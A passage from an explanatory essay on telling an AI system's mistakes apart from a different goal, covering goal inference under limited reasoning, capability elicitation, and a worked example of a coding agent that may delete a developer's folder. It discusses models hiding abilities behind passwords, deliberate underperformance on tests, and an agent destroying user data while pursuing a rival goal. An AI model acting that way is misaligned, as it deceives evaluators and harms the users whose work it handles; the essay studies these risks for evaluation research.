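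Eight people judged ten such runs, six of them inefficient or failed. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's and 0.51 with those of a noisy-choice model. In one run, the agent turned back for a second key, and people inferred that it wanted the blue gem. The noisy-choice model still favoured the yellow gem, because it treats backtracking as a fairly likely kind of noise.

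The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Three quarters of the way through a run, the budgeted model ranked the true goal first in 74% of the gem problems and 87% of the problems in a simulated computer-security task with 20 possible goals. The ordinary noisy-choice model scored 33% and 5%, which is chance level for three goals and for 20. It did badly because its calculations had not converged on such large problems, so the gap is weak evidence about which model describes errors better. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the noisy-choice model the runs in advance, so that its calculations could be concentrated on them, it scored 80% and 100%. But a quarter of the way through the gem problems, the budgeted model was ahead of even this version, by 74% to 44%.

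The simulated agents that made inefficient runs used the same kind of planner as the observer's model, which makes the inference easier. But the model also did reasonably well on runs by five people, with 79% accuracy on the gem problems and 73% on a word-building task. A more basic limitation is that the model chooses from a short list of goals, so it can't detect a goal that nobody thought to include. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) is a later attempt to relax this limitation in robotics by inferring goals as open-ended computer programs.

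### Inferring the size of the budget

Jacob and colleagues treat the budget as something to discover. Each agent or group of agents has its own distribution of budgets, p(β), and the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ p(β) π(a | s; R, β), summed over budgets β.

Here π(a | s; R, β) is the chance that a planner with goal R and budget β takes action a in situation s. Trying every budget would normally be slow, but many search methods work in stages and can give an answer whenever they stop. One run with the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones, so trying them all takes no more computation than trying the largest.

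The model's accuracy in predicting choices varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | What the budget limits | Budget model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | Steps of look-ahead | 44% | 20% |
| Colour-naming game, grouped by players' skill | Rounds of reasoning about the other player | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour-naming game, grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the other player | 82.7% | 83.5% |
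| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Amount of search | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess, grouped by time allowed | Amount of search | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The mazes had five exits with different rewards, and the five simulated agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The rival noisy-choice model showed no significant difference between these agents, while the budget model recovered their budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues had generated the data from the budget model itself, yet it predicted only 44% of moves. They attributed the remaining errors to the rewards it inferred. So even under these ideal conditions, the model inferred the agents' limits more accurately than their goals.

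The language data come from 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. A model with no such reasoning already identified 83.3% of the colours, so there was little left to explain. The budget model did worse than the competing model when the rounds were grouped by difficulty, but the budgets it inferred were still sensible, in that the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally and stronger players sometimes took the listener into account.

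In chess, the rival model kept the amount of search fixed and varied how far players trusted their first impressions. The budget model was only slightly more accurate, but its budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. A constant slip rate would not predict this pattern. The chess study can't help separate limits from goals because it assumes that everyone wants to win, so someone losing on purpose would look like a player with a small budget.

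### Memory, attention and foresight

Agents with limited memory characteristically go back to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated agents that must look at an object in one room, remember it, and then turn left or right at a junction to find its match. At every step, each memory of the object has some chance of disappearing. An agent with perfect memory looks once and goes to the right place. At a 40% chance of loss the agent looks for longer, and at 70% it walks back to look again. At 100% it doesn't look at all and turns at random, because looking doesn't help if it can't remember what it saw.

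Errors are therefore incomplete evidence, because a system that has adapted to a poor memory may spend effort on avoiding them. *Principles of frugal inference and control* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about agents for which using information takes resources. These agents deliberately leave some uncertainty unresolved and make up for it with physical effort. The agent with no memory also behaves the same as one that doesn't care about the clue. Placing the object at the junction would distinguish the two, because the agent would then have nothing to remember.

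Zhu and colleagues could estimate a simulated agent's rate of forgetting from its moves alone, to within about 0.01 after 100 steps. Partway through, their method could not yet distinguish between rates of 0.4 and 0.6, which can produce similar actions. The observer knew the agent's goal and the type of memory failure in advance and had to estimate only the rate.

An observer who mistakes a limit for an unusual goal can predict the wrong errors. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who plans around only some of the objects on the road and tends to ignore ice. They then fitted a model that attends to every object, and let it explain the driver's behaviour by a liking for ice, random noise and impatience. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to arrive. The original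 driver also drove over two particular patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver visited the first and largely avoided the second.

This shows that a limit doesn't have to look like a simple goal plus noise. Some other goal might still fit, since Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a small family of extra rewards.

People also seem to change how far they look ahead from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred one reward function for all players of a road game and let the depth of planning vary with the situation. They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway:

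| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, varying by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copies actions, infers no goal | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited and varying foresight does improve predictions, but the most accurate model has no goal or planner in it. Accuracy in predicting more of the same behaviour is therefore a poor way to choose between explanations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods in economics and machine learning, warns that a model that misidentifies the cause can still fail to predict how people adapt to a new environment. Kim and colleagues propose a more direct test in which experimenters change a person's foresight, for example with time pressure. They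 cite earlier experiments which found that time pressure can make people plan less far ahead.

A language model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row on a small board and extracted every line of play the models considered from 9,696 reasoning traces. The models often wrote out several moves ahead. Yet for every model the researchers could fit, the positions right after each candidate move predicted the model's choice better than the whole search did. When the two predictions differed and one was right, the prediction based on those immediate positions was right 1,236 times and the one based on the whole search was right 512 times.

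Chen and colleagues then edited the reasoning of three models. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the immediate assessment of that move reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference. An observer who assumed the models planned as deeply as their written reasoning would have predicted the wrong errors.

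### When a limit behaves like a goal

The line between bounded reasoning and a different goal is not always sharp. Resource-rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science, explains many apparent biases as good use of limited computation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the approach as including a penalty for thinking in the agent's utility function. In one version, set out in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), an agent examines a further possibility only if the expected improvement in its decision exceeds a threshold, λ.

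Suppose the agent in the two-reward example knows that the 10 is hidden four steps away in a maze where every step opens three new branches. The first three layers contain 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 places, and the fourth contains 81. If the agent searches layer by layer, it examines 80 places on average before it finds the 10, which is 8 more than the 2 it could take instead. If the agent loses 0.05 for each place it examines, it loses 4 on average and should search. If it loses 0.2 for each place, it loses 16 on average and should take the 2.

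An agent that gives up some reward to think less is making a mistake if its goal is reward alone, but not if its goal is reward minus the cost of thinking. The cost can be modeled as part of the planner or part of the reward function, and the agent behaves the same way in both cases. This is the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described, in a much more natural form than their degenerate examples. If the developer pays for the computation and would make the same trade, the intended goal arguably already included the cost.

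Fixed shortcuts make it even harder to tell a limitation from a different goal. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may have a habit of ignoring ice, which saved attention there at little risk. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, attending to an object subtracts 1 point, and a moderate habit of ignoring ice subtracts another 10 for every patch the driver attends to. The habit would still subtract 10 points per patch if attention itself subtracted none, so what began as a way to save attention now works like a dislike of looking at ice.

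An AI system could acquire such a habit in training. Suppose an agent trained with very little computation learns to take the nearest reward. When it is given more computation and the 10 is moved to two steps away, it still takes the 2, like the planner that doesn't value the distant item. Chen and colleagues raise the related possibility that a language model has learned to ignore predictions about distant positions because they are often unreliable. Its short-sightedness would then be a learned policy rather than a lack of capacity.

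The difference still has practical consequences, and developers can test for it by giving the system more resources. Errors caused by a resource limit should then become rarer, but slips and errors from pursuing a different goal should not. A fixed shortcut should also persist, so for a developer it has much in common with a different goal.

However, the test has to supply the right resource. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level it searched more and won more games, so limited computation partly explained its losses. But across models, searching helped because the models considered more candidate moves, not because they looked further ahead. More computation can therefore improve a model's play without correcting its short-sightedness.

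A system also may not use all the budget it is given, or stay within a limit it is told about. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six leading language models sets of problems to solve under a shared budget. Only one model changed strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget more than half the time. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent reads its remaining budget at every turn, but the training method still has to account for overspending. An experimenter should therefore enforce the lower limit and check that the system used the extra budget allowed by the higher one.

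More resources can also make an incompetent attempt worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the budget and the information given to agents estimating redshifts, scored by R², where 1 is a perfect fit and lower is worse. With no extra information, the longest budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because the agents went further with a wrong approach. With some information about the task, the longest budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With full instructions, it made no difference because every run already matched the reference solution. Someone who tested only the agents with no extra information would have seen them do worse as their budget grew, and might have attributed this to a different goal rather than to a lack of information.

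## Measuring what a system can do

To tell whether an agent pursued the intended goal badly or another goal well, we need to know what it could have done, and its failure is poor evidence of that. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of anxiety, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses such cases to distinguish competence, the knowledge behind a skill, from performance, what an observer sees. Psychologists who study people use the distinction to question both successes and failures as evidence about competence. According to the paper, researchers who study language models almost always use it to question successes and rarely to question failures.

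Small changes to a test can greatly change its results. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured models' knowledge of grammar both directly, from the probabilities they assign, and by prompting them. In the best-resourced languages, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters was 47 percentage points more accurate by the direct measure, while the gap for the 27-billion-parameter version was 7 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a finding that its researchers had to withdraw. All 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed worse at common sense, with a deficit of 3.0 points, but this became a gain of 1.7 points when the same 300 questions asked only for the letter of the answer. The letter-only format did not work for logic questions, where it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.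 *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited the ability.

Even with a well-chosen format, an evaluator assumes that the system is trying to give the right answer. This is harmless for most purposes, but when someone suspects that the system has a different goal, that assumption is what is in dispute.

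### Would it succeed if it tried?

Philosophers have often explained ability in terms of trying. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the conditional analysis, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses is a counterexample, since she presumably had the ability to make it. The analysis can also attribute an ability to someone who seems to lack it. In Keith Lehrer's example, a man has a pathological aversion to small red candies, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to.

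Harding and Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning models in 2024. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes their account as saying that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "reliably" resolves the golfer example. The model only has to meet the condition in some set of circumstances, such as under one particular prompt, so failure under a bad prompt doesn't show that it lacks the ability. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, so trying doesn't require a will.

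Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 43 when someone asks for 18 + 25. If it is trying to add, it should answer 44 when the 18 becomes a 19, and still answer 43 when the word "plus" replaces the sign. Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to answer 43 whatever the question. The answer is correct, but it won't change with the numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can add.

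To measure an ability, the tester asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks how many of the rest are right. A model that responds to 60 of 100 sums with a joke and gets 38 of the other 40 right has a raw score of 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. This second figure is less reliable when there are fewer attempts.

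This way of counting helps explain the effect of safety training. A model that has learned to refuse requests for hate speech tries to write it less often, but it may succeed as easily as before when a cleverly written prompt gets it to try. If the training meant that no prompt could get it to try, the model would be like the man with the candies. One repair, from Mandelkern and co-authors, requires that the agent have some practically available action that would lead to the result if tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, so the repair leaves something unexplained.

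### Does this make the diagnosis circular?

To find out whether the coding agent could have kept the developer's folder, we seem to need to know when it is trying to. But the purpose of the diagnosis is to find out whether it was trying.

The definition isn't circular, because an output can pass the test for trying and still be wrong. A model that always forgets to carry will answer 33 to 18 + 25 and 43 to 34 + 19, however the tester words the question, so it counts as trying and failing. But a model that deliberately adds without carrying gives the same answers. This is the puzzle about Johnson, who either adds badly or computes another function well. The test shows that the output depends on the right features of the question, but not that the model is aiming for the correct sum. A tester can therefore mistake a model that competently pursues a nearby goal for one that fails at the intended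 goal, and so underestimate its ability.

Severe incompetence can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a model can add only single digits and guesses at everything else. Its guesses change whenever the tester rewords the question, so the tester discards them as inconsistent. The remaining answers are to easy sums and nearly all correct, which makes the model look much better at addition than it is. The tester could discover this by checking which questions remain, but not from the success rate alone.

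The most promising solution is to measure the ability in a separate situation where both the intended goal and the suspected rival goal require it. Suppose we suspect that the coding agent's only goal is to free disk space. Early in a long session, we tell it that one folder is locked and that any attempt to delete it will end the job immediately. The agent now has a reason to remember the locked folder, whether its goal is to free space or to follow instructions. If it avoids trying to delete that folder hours later, it can keep track of an instruction over a session of that length, whichever goal it has. This test still depends on guessing the rival goal roughly right, because an agent whose goal didn't require finishing the job would have no reason to show the skill.

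### Working definitions

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment on misalignment in a language model, using a definition of capability that doesn't mention trying. Their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python programs. They count a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, by editing the model's internals, or by some other technique that draws on abilities the model already has. They also count it as capable of a task if it can do another task that requires the first, which is the idea behind the locked folder.

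Chen, Tworek and colleagues then call a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it can both output A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Without this last condition, a model that simply misunderstood the request would count as misaligned. They offer these as sufficient conditions and admit that the definition has problems.

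One experiment used 158 programming problems. For 30 of these, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Each prompt asked for a new function, preceded by three correct examples, three buggy examples or none. The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Even with no examples, the models did significantly worse than they could.

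The models succeeded after correct examples, which showed that they could write better code. The other condition was that they could tell what the user wanted. For this, Chen, Tworek and colleagues assumed that a model could easily learn from fine-tuning to detect the instruction to write correct code. They concluded that Codex was misaligned, in the sense that it continued code in the style it found instead of helping the user.

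They also raised what is probably the most important objection. If buggy examples were unlike anything in training, the models might really have been unable to write good code after seeing them. The team thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of such bugs. That seems reasonable, but the growing gap supports it less than it might appear to. With one attempt per problem, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the full problem set and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If buggy examples reduced every model's score by a third, for whatever reason, the gap would be 4.4 points for the small model and 9.6 for the large one. Examples of correct but equally unusual code would have been a useful control.

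Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, adapted the definition to apply to a particular setting. A model is capable of a task in a setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly compared with learning the task from scratch. They needed this because, in their account, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting.

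The difference resembles the philosophical distinction between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player without a racket has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability. Codex's success after correct examples shows a general ability to write good code. The 2022 definition depends on whether the model can also do so when the prompt contains buggy code, and on how much tuning that takes. The result is still open to interpretation, because tuning a model on buggy prompts also makes such prompts familiar. Shah, Varma and colleagues call their definition provisional and give no figure for "quickly".

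Ability also comes in degrees. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) suggests describing a system's ability at mazes by the largest maze it can reliably solve, and inferring such limits from performance on many varied tests. These limits are useful for diagnosing bounded reasoning, which requires knowing whether the failed case was beyond the system's limit, and an average score over mazes of all sizes can't show that.

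### How the methods go wrong

Testers have several ways to find out what a system can do, and each can err in either direction:

| Method | Overestimates ability when | Underestimates it when |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a subtask alone | The full job also requires noticing that the subtask needs doing | The isolated question has an unfamiliar form |
| Supplying correct answers to earlier steps | The supplied answers do much of the work | The obstacle is a step that nobody supplied |
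| Sampling many times | One lucky answer counts as success | Every attempt suffers from the same bad prompt |
| Prompting better | The prompt gives away the answer or the method | The prompt leaves unclear what the tester wants |
| Fine-tuning | The training teaches the skill | The training is too short or goes badly |

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that handle text, images and video. They broke 10 tasks into 46 subtasks, mapped which subtasks depend on which, and wrote more than 33,000 questions. They then measured accuracy on each dependent subtask with no help, with correct answers to the subtasks it depends on, and with incorrect answers to them.

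A low score on an isolated subtask was a poor guide to what limited a model's performance on the full task. In one task with six subtasks, accuracy was lowest on the fifth, but supplying the answer to the second raised accuracy on the final question from 27% to 65%. In the tasks with the most interdependent steps, supplying the answer to the weakest subtask produced only 36% of the improvement that came from supplying all the answers, while supplying the most helpful single answer produced 76%.

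Correct answers to the earlier steps also changed which kind of task looked hardest:

| Kind of subtask | Accuracy without help | With earlier steps supplied | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | About half |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

More than half of the models' errors on the cognitive subtasks came from earlier steps, while most of their spatial and temporal errors remained even when those steps were correct. The unaided scores alone are therefore misleading, because they make reasoning look like the models' weakest skill.

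Part of the gain may come from seeing the problem broken into steps rather than from the facts supplied. On cognitive subtasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with incorrect answers to the earlier steps than with no answers. The comparison between correct and incorrect answers is also imperfect, because Hu and colleagues often drew the correct answers onto the image, for instance as a box around an object, but gave the incorrect ones only as text. They attribute the errors that remain after this help to a lack of the tested ability, at least as far as their map of the steps is complete. That is sensible for their purposes, but a model that wasn't aiming at the right answer would also still make errors after this help.

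#### Sampling many times

Repeated attempts can raise a score considerably. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100, where a problem counted as solved if at least one program passed the tests. A version with further fine-tuning solved 77.5% with 100 attempts. But it solved only 44.5% when the researchers picked one of the 100 programs without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. The 44.5% figure is the better measure of what the model could do for a user who has no tests.

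If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten blind guesses at a question with four options include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. Passing a set of software tests by luck is much harder, so repeated sampling is a safer measure of ability there.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, point out that a language model gives every possible output some chance, so with enough attempts it would count as capable of anything. They therefore treat a question as out of the model's reach if none of 256 answers is right, which gives 95% confidence that the model's chance of success is below about 1.2%. A model can pass this test while rarely succeeding. With a 1.2% chance, it would still solve the question at least once in 100 attempts about 70% of the time, but a coding agent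 that protects a folder in only one run out of 80 does not do so reliably. A tester should decide what rate counts as "reliably" before sampling.

Measuring many attempts instead of one can also change whether training seems to have given a model new abilities. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues trained small models by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. One model's accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, but it could not solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts. Of the problems it had solved in one to four of 256 attempts before training, 16.7% were not solved in any attempt afterwards.

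#### Prompting better

Researchers can check elicitation methods on models whose abilities they have deliberately hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. *The Elicitation Game* used a more robust way of hiding abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting without the password could still bring out the models' actual ability, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, could not.

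A prompt can also fail because the model has no way of knowing what the tester wants. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task designed to be impossible for its method, which works without labelled examples. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, without being told that a poem counted as better if it contained the word "sun". It did no better than chance. It could surely have found the word if asked, so the score doesn't measure its ability to do so. In another test, models had to guess a blogger's gender, which pretrained models can do far better than people. Prompting with human-written labels left some of that ability unused, as did the usual commercial training after pretraining.

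#### Fine-tuning: bringing out a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning is often the strongest of these methods, but a model that succeeds afterwards may have learned the skill from the training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical beforehand, and that accuracy may improve in both cases. They propose to measure how much the model had to learn. Before the model trains on each example, one records how surprising it finds the correct answer, in bits (an answer to which it gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit). The excess description length, or EDL, is the sum of these costs minus what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

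EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on example i after training on the previous i − 1 examples, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each model's loss falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.1. The first reaches 0.1 after two examples, so its EDL is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its excess loss averages 0.45 bits per example and its EDL is about 450 bits. Both models start and finish with the same loss, but the first is much more likely to have had the skill before training.

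Experiments with real models fit this picture. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance when training brings out an existing ability, but not when it teaches a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning is meant to close. So few parameters have little room to store a new skill. These results support the common inference that an agent already knew how to protect folders if it learns to do so from a handful of examples.

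The inference can still go wrong. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the format of the answers also produces a quick early improvement, and that one example can sometimes settle which of many rules applies. Their measure also depends on the training method. The source of the examples matters too. When Kim, Shrestha and colleagues trained a small model on a stronger model's answers to problems it could already sometimes solve, it became more accurate but did not solve a wider range of problems. They found that a model DeepSeek had reportedly trained on 800,000 answers from a stronger DeepSeek model did solve a wider range, and they attribute this to new knowledge in those answers. A tester who used such data to test a model's abilities would partly be measuring what the stronger model knew.

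### Why a high score tells more than a low one

On the conditional analysis, a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Genuine, reliable success under one set of conditions is therefore enough to show the ability, while failure rules out only the conditions tested. A system might also underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

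How much weaker a low score is as evidence than a high score depends on the test. Suppose only 70% of models with an ability would score high, because the prompts are imperfect, and 2% of models without it would score high through luck or memorized answers. A high score then multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by 35, while a low score multiplies the odds that it lacks the ability by only about 3.

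Better elicitation narrows the difference in strength between the evidence from a high score and the evidence from a low one. If 95% of the models with the ability now get a high score, and 2% of the others still get one by luck, a low score shifts the odds by a factor of about 20. But if the testers achieve this through heavy fine-tuning that teaches the skill to 40% of the models that lacked it, a low score is the stronger evidence, because it shifts the odds by a factor of 12 and a high score by only 2.4.

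## Using a capability estimate to infer the goal

Suppose that late in each session the coding agent must choose between a command that spares the developer's folder and one that deletes it, and it spares the folder 60% of the time. This could be because the agent gives the folder great weight but often misjudges what a command will do. It could also be because the agent judges every command correctly but gives the folder almost no weight. Measuring the agent's competence separately can help distinguish these explanations, and a model with only two numbers shows how much it helps.

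### Competence multiplied by value

The model is the Boltzmann-rational planner with two options. If P is the probability of choosing the right one, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × D.

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the agent chooses the right option. Competence, b (β in the earlier formula), is how reliably the agent picks whichever option it values more. D is how much more the agent values the right option than the other one.

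A success rate of 60% gives log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Both b = 0.405 with D = 1 and b = 4.05 with D = 0.1 fit this equally well. Watching the agent make the same choice another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the product bD but would not separate the two factors. This is a small-scale example of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, and here neither explanation is contrived.

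Now give the agent the locked-folder test, in which trying to delete one folder ends the job and so defeats the intended goal and the suspected rival alike. Suppose the agent avoids that mistake 95% of the time, which makes b × D equal to ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944. If b is the same in both settings, it cancels when we divide one product by the other:

D in use / D in the test = 0.405 / 2.944 = 0.138.

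So the agent gives sparing the developer's folder about a seventh of the weight it gives to avoiding the locked one.

The test yields only this ratio, not how much the agent cares in absolute terms. A competence of 2.944 with weights of 1 and 0.138 fits both success rates, but so does a competence of 29.44 with weights of 0.1 and 0.0138. To diagnose the agent, someone also has to say what ratio the intended goal implies. If the developer would mind losing the folder as much as having the job end early, the intended ratio is 1 and the agent's goal looks quite different from the intended one. If anyone could regenerate the test data in a minute, 0.138 may be about right, in which case the agent is pursuing the intended goal and making minor mistakes.

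The calculation fails if competence doesn't transfer from the test to real use. Any drop in competence raises the inferred ratio:

| Competence in use, as a share of competence in the test | Inferred ratio of values |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.138 |
| Half | 0.275 |
| A quarter | 0.55 |
| About a seventh | 1 |

In the last row, the agent cares equally about both folders but is much worse at the real job. The test is therefore informative only to the extent that a sevenfold drop in competence is implausible. Such a drop would be surprising if the test session were as long and cluttered as the real ones, but not if the test were a single question in a fresh session.

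Even with perfect transfer, sampling error with 100 trials in each setting leaves the ratio anywhere between about 0 and 0.28. A test that the agent always passes is also uninformative, because the log-odds are then infinite and the formula gives a ratio of zero whatever the agent does at work.

The formula also assumes that errors become rarer as more depends on the choice. Testers can check this by halving the difference in value between the two options in the test. If the assumption holds, success should fall from 95% to about 81%. An agent with a constant slip rate of 5% would still succeed 95% of the time, so its success rate would contain no information about D.

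### Calibrating competence against a known goal

Researchers who train AI systems on human judgements face the same problem when they try to learn what a person values from choices that contain errors. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers cannot identify the competence parameter without a calibration reward, meaning a goal they already know. They usually leave the parameter out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

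Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, studied how much this default harms reward inference. They gave a simulated person a known reward function on a grid of coloured cells and found the value of b that made the person's choices most likely, using four such reward functions with five pieces of feedback for each. They then used the fitted value to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very error-prone, the fitted value worked much better than assuming b = 1 and about as well as the true value.

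Overestimating competence did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option that is 1 point worse under their true goal. An observer who assumes a competence level of b = 1 expects such a mistake 27% of the time and treats it as mild evidence for the opposite goal, with odds of 2.7 to 1. An observer who assumes b = 5 expects it less than 1% of the time and treats it as much stronger evidence, with odds of 148 to 1. Underestimating b does less harm because, if the person makes no mistakes, the true goal remains among the best-fitting ones for any assumed b. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low estimate of competence when in doubt.

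The advice to guess low about capability suits someone who wants to learn a goal and act on it. But a low guess makes someone trying to detect a harmful goal slower to conclude that a run of bad choices was more than noise.

People also make systematic errors, so Ghosal and colleagues gave their simulated people biases that no value of b describes exactly. Fitting b still helped with short-sighted people, because the fitted value stayed about the same whichever reward they were pursuing. It didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because their fitted value varied a good deal from one reward to another. A value measured with one goal was therefore a poor guide to their competence with the next.

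A stable value of b isn't sufficient either. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, b barely varied between rewards and the model fit their behaviour closely, yet the inference still did worse than one that accounted for the bias. The simulated people cared so little about later rewards that many different reward functions fit their behaviour equally well.

The team also ran a small study with seven people, each of whom worked with five known reward functions, four for calibration and one for the test. Calibration improved inferences from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by giving people slippery controls. It made little difference when people only had to compare two routes, because they already did that almost perfectly.

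All this assumes that the person really adopts the calibration goal. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they need to get someone to adopt a given reward function, which is easy in a grid game and may be hard elsewhere. With a language model, the tester can state the calibration goal in a prompt, but if the model pursues it only partly, the measured b will be too low. The model will then look less competent than it is, and the tester will be more likely to attribute its failures at work to incompetence instead of a different goal.

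### Several agents with the same goal

Another approach compares agents of different ability that share a goal. A slightly worse agent's behaviour can reveal some information about the goal that optimal behaviour doesn't, if we know how much worse the agent is.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes one optimal expert and several suboptimal ones. For each suboptimal expert, the observer knows an upper limit, ξ, on how much less total reward it earns than the optimal one. In the simplest example, which has one real choice, the optimal expert takes action 1 and a suboptimal expert takes action 2. Each action's reward is between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice shows that action 1's reward is at least as high as action 2's, which leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. If ξ is 0.1, the two rewards can also differ by no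 more than 0.1, which leaves only 9.5% of all possible pairs.

For a single choice, the method is almost trivial, because a limit on the expert's loss is already a limit on how much the choice matters. The method is more useful in longer tasks, where one limit on the total loss constrains many separate choices. If the lesser expert takes a particular wrong action about five times and loses at most 0.1 in total, each instance accounts for a loss of no more than about 0.02.

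An extra expert helps only where it does something the optimal one doesn't, and one with a very loose limit adds nothing even then. Poiani and colleagues also prove that the smaller set of rewards can take more data to estimate, particularly when the suboptimal experts choose at random and rarely take any given action.

Real systems seldom come with an optimal expert to compare them with. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need one. It takes a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. It also fixes the scale of the rewards, since otherwise shrinking the rewards enough would make any agent look nearly optimal.

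Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. The paper proves that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator does enough that earlier ones haven't and its declared limit is low enough. This condition is demanding because the limit may have to be very low. For example, if earlier demonstrators have covered 50 state-action pairs and the new one spends a fifth of its time on other pairs, its limit must be below 0.2/50, or 0.004.

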